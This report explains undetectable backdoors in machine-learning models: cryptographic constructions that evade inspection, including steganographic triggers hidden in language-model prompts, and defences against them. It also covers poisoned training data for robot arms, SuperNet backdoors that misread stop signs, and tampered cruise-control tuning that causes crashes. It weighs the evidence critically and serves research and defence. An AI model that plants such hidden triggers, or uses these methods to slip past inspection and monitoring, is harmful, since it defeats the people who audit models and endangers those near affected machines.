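A model is robust if small changes to an input do not change its answer. A buyer might reasonably ask a laboratory to certify this before the model controls a machine. Suppose a training method produced models with no adversarial examples. A dishonest trainer could still use the signature construction to make a model in which every input has a nearby input that fools it, and no efficient black-box test could distinguish this model from a robust one. A laboratory that certifies models by querying them would have to pass both or fail both. A laboratory that reads the weights faces this problem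 only with training methods for which a white-box backdoor exists.

Goldwasser and colleagues also argued that a planted backdoor is more dangerous than a natural adversarial example because it needs a smaller change to the input. For an input of *d* numbers, they put the size of the change at about *d*^ε for a backdoor, where ε is small, and about √*d* for a natural adversarial example. If *d* is a million and ε is 1/4, these sizes are about 32 and 1,000, though such formulas leave out constant factors.

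For random features, the trainer's key seems to give him little that a capable outsider could not obtain. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples even stronger than those the key provides. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The backdoor remains undetectable, so the same method must also work on honest models of this type. Otherwise, it would serve as a test for the backdoor.

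### The limits of the theorem

The white-box proof covers networks with a single layer of random weights, but networks that steer vehicles or robots have many trained layers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the single random layer makes the problem easier for the attacker in two ways. The inspector compares the weights with a known random distribution, which the attacker can imitate, and the planted signal does not have to persist through further layers.

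The theorem also requires an attacker who trains the model or at least controls the random numbers. It does not cover someone who can only slip examples into the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues think that data poisoning probably does not meet their standard, because existing statistical methods can detect its traces. The theorem also does not apply to accidents. If the person detector fails on a striped jacket because of a gap in the training images, the fault is not hidden by cryptography.

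The lattice assumption is unproven, and it describes only what happens as the numbers grow, so an attacker cannot use it to work out how large a particular model must be for the backdoor to be safe from a good codebreaker. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they built the random-features backdoor for *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. One of the team works at a US National Security Agency laboratory and the others at Old Dominion University in Virginia. They needed only standard scientific software and no special cryptographic tools.

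Their main test model had 64 input values and 1,200 features. It classified 68.8 per cent of ordinary inputs correctly, compared with 68.4 per cent for a clean model. Adding the key changed its answer in 86.9 per cent of trials, and in more than 99 per cent after the team corrected a poorly chosen parameter. Six statistical comparisons with clean models or clean random weights showed no significant difference.

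These results show that the mechanism works, but they are weak evidence that it is undetectable. The largest model had 128 inputs, and Collins and colleagues stress that they have not shown such sizes to be cryptographically hard. They also found no significant difference between two clean models, which indicates that the tests do not raise false alarms, but not that they would catch a real backdoor. The team did not try an inspector who chooses each query based on earlier answers.

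One control experiment supports the criticism by Bogdanov and colleagues. Adding a random false key changed the answer in about 49 per cent of trials. If the false keys were as large as the real one, someone without the real key would need only about two attempts, on average, to change a given answer.

Collins and colleagues also mention a risk for the attacker that the theorem does not cover. Each use of the backdoor adds the same key to an input. An operator who logs inputs could notice the repeated pattern, even though inspecting the model itself would not reveal the backdoor.

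### Extensions to larger networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) showed that a backdoor can both escape white-box inspection and resist copying if the trainer scrambles the model before release. Whether a backdoor could do both was still an open question in 2022. A company may have honest reasons to scramble a model, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data.

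The scrambling method is called indistinguishability obfuscation. It rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell the original from any other program of the same size that behaves identically. In the scheme of Kalavasis and colleagues, every trainer converts the finished network into a logic circuit, obfuscates the circuit and turns it back into a network. A dishonest trainer adds a backdoor to the circuit before obfuscating it.

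Obfuscation alone does not hide the backdoor, because a backdoored circuit and an honest one behave differently when the trigger is present. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore use a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret into a longer string that looks random. The backdoor activates only when the input contains a secret that the generator turns into a particular stored string. If the trainer had stored a truly random string instead, almost certainly no such secret would exist. With 128-bit secrets and 256-bit strings, at most one string in 2¹²⁸ has a matching secret.

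A circuit with a truly random string therefore has a lock that no key fits, so it behaves exactly like an honest circuit. Obfuscation makes these two circuits indistinguishable, and the generator makes a lock with no key indistinguishable from one that has a key. Together, these steps hide the working backdoor from white-box inspection. A digital signature prevents copying.

The same paper extends the idea to language models. Text has no faint shades to hide a signature in, so Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography, which hides one message inside another. The trigger would be hidden in a prompt that reads normally. They assume that a suitable way of hiding it exists.

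Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as "purely theoretical", and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* still called this form of obfuscation impractical in 2026. Bogdanov and colleagues add that even the honest models in the scheme must contain obfuscated circuits, so they don't resemble the networks people normally train. A buyer could avoid these backdoors by refusing obfuscated models.

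Other researchers have come closer to real networks by accepting weaker guarantees. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes an earlier backdoor for transformers, the networks behind most language models. No efficient inspector can set it off, even if she can see all the weights, but she may be able to tell that the model is not ordinary. The paper also presents a new backdoor for modern image classifiers, which Bogdanov and colleagues report withstood several defences in experiments. They describe another 2026 construction that applies the sparse-pattern problem to already trained classifiers.

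Bogdanov and colleagues prove that some backdoors cannot be found in deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be random and fixed and must compress the input. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The inputs must be whole numbers, as pixel values usually are. This backdoor works in the opposite direction from the others, because a large change to the input leaves the output almost the same. They warn that an attacker could use this to produce false negatives in sensitive systems. As a proof of concept, they tried the backdoor on a network for small pictures of clothing.

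In this case even an inspector with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage over a coin toss. If the first layer compresses *n* input values to *m*, the advantage is at most about √(*m*/*n*), apart from a logarithmic factor. With a million inputs and *m* = 100, that is about 0.01, which is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and an efficient test can achieve an advantage of that order. Under standard lattice assumptions, however, an outsider cannot feasibly find pairs of inputs like those the key provides. An honest trainer could use such a key to prove that a model came from them.

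### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The 2022 proof's co-author Or Zamir compared a defence that works on clean and backdoored models alike to handwashing, which people do without knowing whether there are germs on their hands. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea mathematically.

It goes back to a method from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds two numbers but gives a wrong answer for 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results, so that *u* cancels out. (All the arithmetic wraps around at some maximum, like hours on a clock, so *x* + *u* is as random as *u*.) If the errors are independent, all three answers are correct about 61 per cent of the time. The user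 repeats the calculation with fresh values of *u* and takes the most frequent result. After 101 rounds, the correct sum has a majority with a probability of about 99 per cent.

The program receives only random questions, never the original one, which defeats a backdoor. An attacker can make the program answer one chosen input wrongly, but if it answered many ordinary inputs wrongly, it would fail the buyer's accuracy test.

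Some models should follow a linear rule, in which the output changes in proportion to each input variable. For these models, Goldwasser and colleagues pick two random points that lie on a straight line with the input in question, query the model at both, and extend the line through the two values to estimate the output at that input. They repeat this and take the median of the estimates. The number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables, and the defender needs no new training data.

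The method loses accuracy because extending a line magnifies small errors. In the basic version, guaranteeing a result to within ±δ for a model with *n* inputs requires the supplied model to be accurate to within δ/(20*n*) on nearly all ordinary inputs. For example, if a model estimates a pressure from 100 sensor readings and the buyer wants a result guaranteed to within 1 bar, the supplied model must be accurate to within 0.0005 bar on nearly all ordinary inputs. An improved version magnifies errors less if the noise in the true measurements is harmless.

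The guarantees depend on the true relationship between inputs and answers, which the attacker does not control. Goldwasser and colleagues cover relationships that are close to linear or polynomial, as well as some simple yes-or-no rules, such as short decision trees. They also prove that no such defence can work for every kind of data. A sensor's calibration may be close enough to linear for the proofs to apply, but they do not cover recognising a person in a million-pixel image.

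A more familiar defence, randomised smoothing, runs the model on several noisy copies of the input and averages its answers. The 2022 paper showed that this can neutralise a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the change the attacker makes to the input. But a trainer who knows how much noise the buyer will add can design a trigger that needs a larger change. According to the 2024 paper, the trainer can also make the model give the same wrong answer for a chosen input and everything near it, including the noisy copies.

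*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), by Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, studies when defence is possible. It treats the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender, in which the attacker's backdoor must work for a randomly chosen trigger. If both sides have unlimited computing power, defending against the backdoor is as hard as learning the task from examples. With realistic limits, defence is easier than learning for some kinds of model, but impossible for those complex enough to contain obfuscated programs.

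The game picks the trigger at random, but real attackers choose their own, so defending is easier in the game than in practice. This strengthens the negative result, because a defence that fails against a random trigger will not do better against a carefully chosen one. It also makes the positive results less reassuring. Large neural networks can represent very complicated programs, which suggests that the negative result applies to them, but a particular trained network need not contain such a program.

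### What a buyer can still establish

A buyer cannot treat a clean inspection as proof that a model trained by someone else has no backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk. Inspection is still worthwhile, because scanners find some cruder backdoors and few attackers are likely to need a cryptographic one.

The buyer is in a better position if she can specify the training herself and only needs someone else's computers, because the trainer can then prove mathematically that he ran the agreed program on the agreed data. The random-features backdoor passes this check, so the buyer must also supply the random numbers or have several independent parties, at least one of them honest, generate them together. Producing such proofs takes considerably more computing than the training alone.

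A factory that buys a finished person detector usually also pays for the supplier's expertise. The factory did not choose the training method and may not be able to judge it, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not solve this case. Asking for the weights and training images would expose a careless attacker and make a later investigation easier, but the factory still could not rule out a backdoor. The decision to install the detector therefore depends partly on how far the factory trusts the supplier and on what else would stop the arm if the detector missed a person.

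## Poisoned models in robots and vehicles

A backdoor can pass a buyer's tests without using cryptography. Researchers have planted much simpler backdoors in the neural networks that control robot arms, and the robots behaved normally until the trigger appeared. Some experiments used physical arms and others only simulated ones. Two studies of networks that read traffic signs for cars, from 2017 and 2025, tested them on pictures, not in a vehicle. The robot and traffic-sign experiments all counted failed tasks or misread images and did not measure injuries or damage.

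### From camera images to movement

Most of the robot arms in these experiments run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. The model also receives the current angle of each joint. It outputs each action as a list of numbers. *BadVLA* (2025) describes a version that uses seven: three for how far the hand should move in each direction, three for how far it should turn, and one for the gripper. Other models output a target angle for every joint.

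One of the smaller models, smolVLA, has about 450 million weights and produces 50 actions at a time, according to *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026). The arm carries out the actions in order, the cameras take new pictures, and the model calculates the next batch. A small error can grow because each movement changes what the cameras see. If the gripper ends up five millimetres too far to the left, the next images differ slightly from those in the training data, and the next batch of actions may be further off.

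A robot arm learns its movements from human demonstrations instead of being programmed with them. An operator guides the arm through a task, often by moving a second arm that it copies, while a computer records the images, the joint angles and the instruction. Each recording is called an episode. Training adjusts the model's weights until its actions resemble the operator's.

Few developers can record enough episodes to train a model from scratch. OpenVLA, another open model, was trained on 970,000 demonstrations. Developers usually download a base model instead and fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of episodes from their own task. They also share recordings. LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, gives laboratories and hobbyists a common format, and its community collection has included 481 datasets with about 22,900 episodes. An attacker can therefore contribute poisoned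 recordings or publish a base model that already has a backdoor.

### Three recordings among 323

Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, tested on a physical robot how much harm a few malicious recordings can do. The robot, a cheap 3D-printable arm called the SO-101, had to pick up a blue Lego brick from a random position and put it on a black square. An experienced operator recorded 400 episodes of 15 seconds each, 80 of them for testing. Bühler and Schutera trained three versions of smolVLA on the remaining 320 episodes plus zero, one or three poisoned ones. In the poisoned episodes, the instruction contained an odd extra word and the recorded action was the same fixed pose, whatever the cameras showed.

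Each version then attempted the task 120 times on the physical arm, 30 with an ordinary instruction and 90 with the trigger word at the beginning, middle or end of the instruction. An attempt succeeded if the brick was on the square within 30 seconds.

| Poisoned episodes | Share of training data | Success without trigger word | Success with trigger word | Behaviour with trigger word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
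| 0 | 0% | about 50% | 27.8% | Attempted the task, with more failures |
| 1 | 0.3% | about 50% | 6.7% | Moved plausibly but rarely finished |
| 3 | 0.9% | about 50% | 0% | Locked into the fixed pose |

The trigger worked anywhere in the sentence, although it appeared only at the beginning in the poisoned episodes. The small number of poisoned episodes was enough, probably because no clean episode contained the trigger word, so nothing in the training data contradicted the planted association.

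The untampered version also did worse when it met the unfamiliar word, falling from 50 to 27.8 per cent, so the effect of the poisoning is only the further fall from 27.8 per cent. Bühler and Schutera trained only one model at each level of poisoning, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the result for a single poisoned episode. Chance is unlikely to explain the third version's result, because the arm went to the planted pose.

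The researchers call the attack stealthy because clean performance stayed at about 50 per cent. With 30 attempts per model, that figure has a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points, so the experiment rules out a collapse but could have missed a moderate loss. When a robot fails half the time, one more dropped brick is unlikely to be investigated, which makes sabotage easier to hide, as the constant breakages did at Natanz.

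The model with one poisoned episode also passed a check that engineers might reasonably rely on. Bühler and Schutera gave each version the 80 test episodes and compared the joint angles it predicted with those the operator had used. They converted the errors to a scale on which 0 was the worst result in the experiment and 1 the best. The model with one poisoned episode scored 0.94 both with and without the trigger word, but on the physical arm it failed in 84 of 90 attempts with the word present. The scale is coarse because the frozen arm's very large errors set its lower end. The gap between the score and the physical results is also consistent with errors accumulating as a robot moves, which a comparison with stored recordings cannot show.

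### Finding the poisoned recordings

The poisoned episodes in this experiment were easy to spot. Each one repeated a single still image throughout, so a reviewer would have noticed that nothing moved, and a simple program could have searched for such episodes. Watching all 10.6 million frames in the LeRobot community collection at 30 frames per second would take one person about 100 hours, which is tedious but possible. A more careful attacker would use recordings that look like real work, and the reviewer would then have to judge whether each movement matched its instruction.

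Bühler and Schutera estimate that an attacker would need about 230 poisoned episodes to make up 1 per cent of that collection. The attacker could make them from existing recordings, without owning a robot. Their figure assumes that the attack's success depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. Research on language models suggests that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as the training data grows, in which case far fewer than 230 episodes might be enough. Nobody has established whether the share or the number matters for robots, and the experiment covered only one task, one model and one trigger word.

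### How researchers count a successful attack

Bühler and Schutera report the robot's success at its task, not an attack success rate. *BadVLA* and at least one later paper do give an attack success rate, but they calculate it by comparing a tampered model with an untampered one instead of counting how often a planted behaviour occurs:

attack success rate = (1 − *T*/*T*₀) × (*C*/*C*₀)

*T* is the tampered model's task success with the trigger, and *C* is its success without it. *T*₀ and *C*₀ are the untampered model's results under the same two conditions. The maximum is 100 per cent. The first factor is high if the trigger ruins the task, and the second is low if the tampering has damaged ordinary performance.

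For the Lego experiment, this formula gives about 76 per cent with one poisoned episode (1 − 6.7/27.8) and 100 per cent with three. It counts every additional failure as a success for the attacker, whether the arm misses a brick by a centimetre or swings at a bystander.

### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

A backdoor in a downloaded model can survive fine-tuning on trustworthy recordings, as *BadVLA* showed in simulation. The attacker controls the training of the base model and alters the part that processes images, so that an object such as a red mug produces abnormal signals inside the network. The other parts learn the task from clean data only. When the mug is in view, they receive signals unlike any in their training, and the arm starts normally but gradually drifts off course. The attacker does not plant a particular movement, so an inspector could not look for one.

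The backdoor attack had average success rates of 96 to 98 per cent with three different triggers. After further training on new simulated tasks, the rate was still between 71.2 and 100 per cent.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, repeated the *BadVLA* attack and found that it survived much less well. After fine-tuning on clean data, its average success rate in simulation was 31.7 per cent on OpenVLA and 45.2 per cent on another model, π0.5. They object that *BadVLA* assumes an attacker who can influence the user's own fine-tuning. They were comparing the attack with their own method, so the lower figures also need independent confirmation.

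Zhou and colleagues' method depends on fine-tuning changing some parts of a model much more than others. They found that the parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those that handle joint positions and produce movements. A backdoor confined to the stable parts had an attack success rate of 95.3 per cent after clean fine-tuning in simulation. The rate was 42.2 per cent when they spread the backdoor across the whole model and 10.8 per cent when they put it in the parts that change most. This comparison is good evidence for their explanation, because only the location of the backdoor differed.

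They then tried the backdoor on a physical laboratory robot arm, the Franka Research 3, using everyday objects as triggers. In one demonstration, the robot knocked over a water bottle as instructed, but failed when the trigger, a blue mug, was on the table.

| Task | Untampered model | Tampered, no trigger | Tampered, trigger in view | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock an object over | 46% | 44% | 8% | 78.6% |
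| Cover an object with a towel | 24% | 23% | 6% | 71.9% |
| Put an object in a box | 18% | 18% | 2% | 88.9% |

The average attack success rate is 79.8 per cent, but the robot was bad at these tasks even without the trigger. In the towel task, the trigger reduced success from 23 to 6 per cent, so it caused about 17 extra failures per hundred attempts. The experiment shows that the backdoor outlasted clean training and still affected a real arm, but not that somebody could disable a reliable industrial robot four times out of five.

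Two simple defences also failed in simulation. Heavy compression of the camera images reduced the attack success rate only to 87.5 per cent, probably because a mug is still recognisable in a poor picture. Resetting a fifth of the model's parts left the rate at 90.4 per cent. A buyer who adapts a base model with clean recordings therefore still depends on whoever trained the base model.

### A trigger in the starting position

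Lighting, distance and camera angle can prevent a visual trigger from working. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using a robot arm's starting position as the trigger. An arm normally begins each task from a standard pose. In their experiment, a slightly different pose activated the backdoor, and the arm then moved in a way that made the task fail. In one demonstration, the arm left a tennis ball almost where it had started.

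They tested five models on five tasks with a physical SO-101 arm, running 100 trials for each task. Ten per cent of the training episodes were poisoned. The tampered models failed in 89.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials that began from the trigger pose. From the standard pose, the untampered models mostly succeeded in 80 to 100 per cent of trials, and the tampered models' success rates were at most 3.7 percentage points lower. These robots were far more dependable than those in the Lego and towel experiments, so the backdoor accounts for most of the failures.

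In simulation, two earlier backdoors with visual triggers, including *BadVLA*, performed about as well as the starting-position trigger, but on the same physical arm their attack success rates were only 36 to 76 per cent. Simulation results may therefore exaggerate the danger of visual triggers, which have to work under real lighting.

An acceptance test that always starts from the standard pose cannot find this backdoor, however many attempts it includes. Checking the camera images does not help either, because the images are genuine. When Guo and colleagues halved the image quality, the attack success rate remained at 86 per cent, and the robot became noticeably worse at its ordinary work.

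The attacker has to influence the training data and later set the arm's starting position. Guo and colleagues imagine a maintenance technician who calibrates the joints and can leave one a few degrees off. Such an insider is plausible, but few people have that access. A factory could also block the attack cheaply by having separate software refuse to start a task unless the joint angles match the standard pose. This would work only if the trigger pose lies outside the permitted tolerance.

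### Control over a single action

An attacker who can only make a task fail has little control over what the robot does instead. *AttackVLA* (2025) describes a more specific backdoor, called TabVLA, that makes the gripper open whenever the trigger appears. Dropping a Lego brick is a nuisance, but a factory robot might be holding a heavy casting above somebody's feet.

DropVLA, another targeted backdoor, causes a harmful movement only when a visual patch is in view and the instruction contains particular words, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), an overview of attacks on these models. A tester who showed the robot the patch without using those words would see nothing unusual.

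An attacker who could make a robot arm perform a chosen harmful action at the right moment would be more dangerous than one who could make it fail a grasp. The physical tests by Bühler and Schutera, Zhou and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues are weak evidence of how reliably an attacker could do this, because they all scored the robot on whether it completed its task.

### The stop sign

Research on backdoors in vehicles goes back to a traffic-sign experiment in *BadNets* (2017). The attacker is a company that trains a sign-recognition network for a customer and poisons the training images. The trigger is a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of a sign. The network classified more than 90 per cent of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. The experiment tested only image recognition and did not involve a car.

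George Mason University (2025) used the same example, a car that drives through a stop sign because it reads it as a speed limit sign, to illustrate a different attack that alters a single bit of a model. In both scenarios the car contains one network, so a tester at least knows which network to examine.

### One network that contains many

A SuperNet is a large neural network from which a computer can select many smaller ones. These subnetworks share weights, so the computer can switch between them without loading another file. *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that reads traffic signs. In a storm, the car drives slowly and uses a large subnetwork, which is accurate but takes longer to respond. In sunshine, it drives faster and switches to a smaller, quicker one. A typical SuperNet can form up to 10¹⁹ subnetworks. Training a SuperNet can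 take more than a thousand hours on graphics processors, so organisations often share finished ones, and a backdoor could spread with them.

The subnetworks of a SuperNet share weights, which ordinarily makes a backdoor easier to find. When Oygenblik and colleagues poisoned a SuperNet in the conventional way, the backdoor was detectable in all 1,000 subnetworks they sampled, so a tester would have needed to examine only one. They then developed VillainNet, a training method that confines the backdoor to a chosen subnetwork and some similar ones. This attack works only if the sign is marked and an affected subnetwork is running. If the target is the subnetwork for storms, test drives in good weather would not reveal the backdoor, even if the car passed a marked sign.

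The experiments used two SuperNets and two standard image datasets, one of traffic signs and one of everyday things such as animals and vehicles. The abstract reports an attack success rate of about 99 per cent. On traffic signs, the rate in the target subnetwork ranged from 75.0 to 99.6 per cent and was close to 99 in only five of the twelve tests. In the other subnetworks that Oygenblik and colleagues used for comparison, the backdoor worked less than 7 per cent of the time, apart from one case of 17 per cent. The poisoned networks still classified about 94 to 96 per cent of ordinary signs correctly.

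Georgia Tech's *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles* goes well beyond these results in describing an attack that is almost certain to succeed once triggered and gives the attacker control of the vehicle. The researchers changed the labels a network gave to pictures. They did not test a vehicle, and mislabeling a sign would not let anyone steer one.

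### What 66 times the effort means

Oygenblik and colleagues also conclude that finding the backdoor takes about 66 times as much computing as testing a conventionally poisoned SuperNet. They obtained this figure by poisoning a SuperNet in twelve ways, sampling 1,000 subnetworks each time and counting those in which the attack success rate stood out statistically. A tester who picks subnetworks at random needs an average of 1/*q* attempts to find one that stands out, where *q* is the fraction that do. In the hardest case, 4 out of 1,000 stood out, so the tester would need an average of 250 attempts.

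The twelve average search lengths range from about 15 to 250 attempts. Their median is about 30, but a few difficult cases raise the mean to 66. A careful tester would want more certainty than an average search provides. By the rule of three, a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected subnetwork requires about 3/*q* attempts, or three times the average. That is roughly 200 attempts when the average is 66, and 750 in the hardest case.

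The calculation also gives the tester an unrealistic advantage, because Oygenblik and colleagues measured each subnetwork's attack success rate with pictures that contained the trigger. A buyer does not know the trigger and would have to run a backdoor scanner on every subnetwork. That would take 66 times the work of one scan, and the figure of 66 assumes that the scan works. In the hardest case, the backdoor worked at most 11.1 per cent of the time in any of the 1,000 sampled subnetworks, compared with 99.4 per cent in the target. A scanner might well miss such a weak effect in all 1,000.

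A manufacturer can make the problem much smaller by testing only the subnetworks its product will use. If a car switches among five, testing them all takes about five times as much work as testing one. The software must then be unable to select any other subnetwork, and the manufacturer must repeat the tests if an update changes the list or the weights. A buyer who receives a SuperNet without knowing which subnetworks it will use can't narrow the tests this way.

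### From a failed task to an injury

The attackers in these studies need very different kinds of access. Contributing three recordings to a shared dataset takes little skill, but someone must then train a robot's model on that dataset and later give the robot an instruction containing the trigger word. Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who controls a base model before its release and can persuade people to download it. For VillainNet, the attacker must tamper with the SuperNet's training and know how the vehicle chooses between subnetworks. Oygenblik and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would need to know a real system well to use their method on it.

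The consequences of a trigger depend on the machine. The arm in the Lego experiment stopped working, which is often the safest thing a stationary robot can do. Stopping could be dangerous for a robot holding up a load. Guo and colleagues warn that a robot with a backdoor could knock things over, crush fragile objects or move unpredictably towards people, but they tested only whether it completed tasks such as opening a drawer. The Binghamton experiment with the plastic knife and hand came closer to a harmful act, although the tampered model planned the steps of a task and did not control each movement.

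A robot arm can injure someone only if it is strong or fast enough, a person is within reach when the trigger appears, and the other safeguards fail. A misread stop sign causes a collision only if there is traffic at the junction and neither the driver nor another system brakes. If the trigger is a common object such as a blue mug, its chance appearances will often happen when nobody is nearby, but an attacker who can see the machine can wait to show it until somebody is.

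## Tampered controllers and structural monitoring

In a robot or a car, a neural network often determines where the machine should go, and a simpler program called a controller works the motors, brakes or steering to get it there. A saboteur can tamper with the controller rather than the neural network, even if the controller consists of only three numbers. A model that monitors a bridge or a metal part for cracks can also cause damage if it fails to report one. Researchers have planted backdoors in both kinds of system. They tested the controllers in a driving simulator and on small lab vehicles, and the crack detector on a metal plate in a lab.

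### Feedback control

A feedback controller measures how far a machine is from where it should be, applies a correction and measures again. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the vehicle ahead, repeats this cycle continually. If the car should be 30 metres behind but is 35, the error is 5 metres and the controller speeds the car up.

One of the most common types is the PID controller, whose name stands for proportional, integral and derivative. The proportional term responds to the present error. The integral term responds to the error that has accumulated over time, which corrects a persistent gap, such as one that a long hill causes. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, so the controller eases off when the gap is already closing. The command *u* is the sum of the three:

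*u* = *Kp* × *e* + *Ki* × ∑(*e* × Δ*t*) + *Kd* × Δ*e*/Δ*t*

Here *e* is the error, Δ*t* is the time between measurements and Δ*e* is the change in the error since the last measurement. *Kp*, *Ki* and *Kd* are fixed numbers called gains. Suppose the gains are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.3, the error is 5 metres, down from 6 metres a second ago, and the accumulated error is 20 metre-seconds. The controller then commands an acceleration of 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.4 metres per second squared.

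The controller's gains determine whether the car closes the gap smoothly, overshoots or swings back and forth. Engineers can set them by hand but often use a program that calculates them from recordings of past commands and the car's responses. An attacker who alters the recordings can therefore influence the gains.

### A loop that passes its tests

A controller that works well in one situation may fail in another. Suppose a motor positions a tool, and the tool is 10 millimetres off target. At each step the controller applies a correction of *k* times the error, and the tool moves *g* millimetres for each unit of correction. After the step,

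new error = (1 − *kg*) × old error

The engineers choose *k* = 0.5 and test the machine with a heavy tool, for which *g* is about 1. Each step halves the error, from 10 millimetres to 5, 2.5 and 1.25. Later, a worker fits a much lighter tool that moves five times as far for the same correction. The factor is now 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −1.5, so each step moves the tool past the target to a point 1.5 times as far away on the other side. The errors are 10, −15, 22.5 and −33.75 millimetres, and they keep growing until something stops the machine or a part breaks.

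The error shrinks only if *kg* is between 0 and 2, so when *k* = 0.5, *g* must stay below 4. More tests near *g* = 1 would not reveal this limit.

Tampering could even improve the test results. With *k* = 0.9, each step at *g* = 1 removes nine tenths of the error instead of half, so the machine settles faster. But the errors now grow once *g* exceeds about 2.2. Unlike the weights of a neural network, the number 0.9 is easy to read, but an engineer cannot tell whether it is safe without knowing how the machine will respond in every condition it may meet.

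### A trigger made of movement

*BADControl*, a paper by Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, demonstrates a planted fault that works without any change in the machine. A vehicle under feedback control amplifies some rhythms more than others, just as well-timed pushes send a child on a swing higher than equally strong pushes at another rhythm. The attack alters the data used to tune the controller so that the resulting gains strongly amplify one rhythm, which the attacker can later supply.

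The attacker in this scenario can change part of the data that a manufacturer uses for tuning, for example by compromising the data recorders in its test cars or corrupting recordings from an outside supplier. He also needs a mathematical model of how the vehicle responds. The attack excludes any change that would make the vehicle unstable in the way the toy loop is at *g* = 5, because the designers would notice and discard the controller.

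The changes to the data can be very small. In one lane-keeping test, Burbano and colleagues altered 10 per cent of the data, each value by no more than a thousandth of the largest value in the set. The maximum amplification at any frequency rose from 1 to about 2.5. When they limited each change to four ten-thousandths of the largest value, the maximum reached only about 1.1, so an attacker who makes smaller changes to be less noticeable gets a weaker backdoor.

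The trigger is physical, so the attacker produces it in the car's surroundings and does not have to break into its computers. For cruise control, the attacker drives two places ahead of the victim and repeatedly speeds up and slows down. The car between them has an untampered cruise control, which follows these changes in speed and passes the pattern on to the victim. If the attack works, the victim hits the middle car and the attacker drives away undamaged. For lane keeping, the trigger is a series of patches on the road that make the camera's estimate of the lane centre swing from side to side as the car passes over them.

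### Crashes in simulation and in the laboratory

The team tested PID controllers and linear-quadratic regulators (LQR), another common type, which multiplies each measurement, such as distance or relative speed, by its own gain. They simulated cruise control at speeds from 72 to 104 kilometres per hour. They also installed a tampered controller on a small robotic vehicle that followed another one at about one metre per second and measured the distance between them with a laser scanner.

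| Test | Attacker's manoeuvre | Crashes, untampered controller | Crashes, tampered controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car, PID | Up to 3 m/s² | 0% | 33.3% |
| Simulated car, PID | 3.5 to 5 m/s² | 0% | 100% |
| Simulated car, LQR | Up to 3 m/s² | 0% | 77.8% |
| Simulated car, LQR | 3.5 to 5 m/s² | 0% | 100% |
| Robotic vehicle | Speed changes of 0.25 m/s | 0% | 50% |
| Robotic vehicle | Speed changes of 0.5 or 0.75 m/s | 0% | 100% |

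The comparison with untampered controllers under the same manoeuvres is good evidence that the backdoor caused the crashes. But the crash rate of 100 per cent in the paper's abstract applies only to the more violent manoeuvres. An acceleration of 3.5 metres per second squared takes a car from a standstill to 100 kilometres per hour in about eight seconds. Someone alternating between such acceleration and equally hard braking on a motorway would be conspicuous, and a human driver in the victim's car might well take over. In the simulation, no driver intervened and no other system took evasive action.

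The attacker does not have to perform the manoeuvre perfectly. Moderate random errors in their acceleration did not reduce the number of crashes, and about 60 per cent of the crashes still occurred with larger errors.

In the lane-keeping test, the tampered PID controller let the car cross the lane boundary by 62 per cent of its own width, or about 1.3 metres. The tampered LQR controller let it cross by 43 per cent. The untampered car did not cross the boundary, but it also swerved about 75 centimetres from the centre of the lane, because Burbano and colleagues had chosen the weakest disturbance that would push it to the boundary. The backdoor therefore turned a swerve within the lane into a dangerous one.

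A controller can also be a neural network. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes a backdoor in a neural network that controls a wheeled robot. The backdoor's trigger depends on the robot's position and destination. In simulation, the robot behaved normally until the trigger occurred and then left its course.

### Searching for the dangerous rhythm

Without the trigger, the robotic vehicles did not collide. Burbano and colleagues also tried to find the backdoor with Acero, a program that searches for driving manoeuvres that cause crashes. In 30 runs on each type of controller, over more than 15 hours, Acero found one crash with the PID controller and none with the LQR. At every step, Acero chose the action that brought the two cars closest to a collision. The trigger requires the attacker to let the gap grow for a while before it closes quickly,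 so Acero abandoned the triggering manoeuvre at the start.

This result shows a weakness in one search strategy, and another kind of test might do much better. This trigger is essentially a single frequency, whereas a patch of pixels can take an enormous number of forms. An engineer could therefore calculate the amplification at a few hundred frequencies and look for a peak, which is how the researchers measured the attack. But she would need a reliable model of the vehicle, and one fitted to the same poisoned recordings could be wrong.

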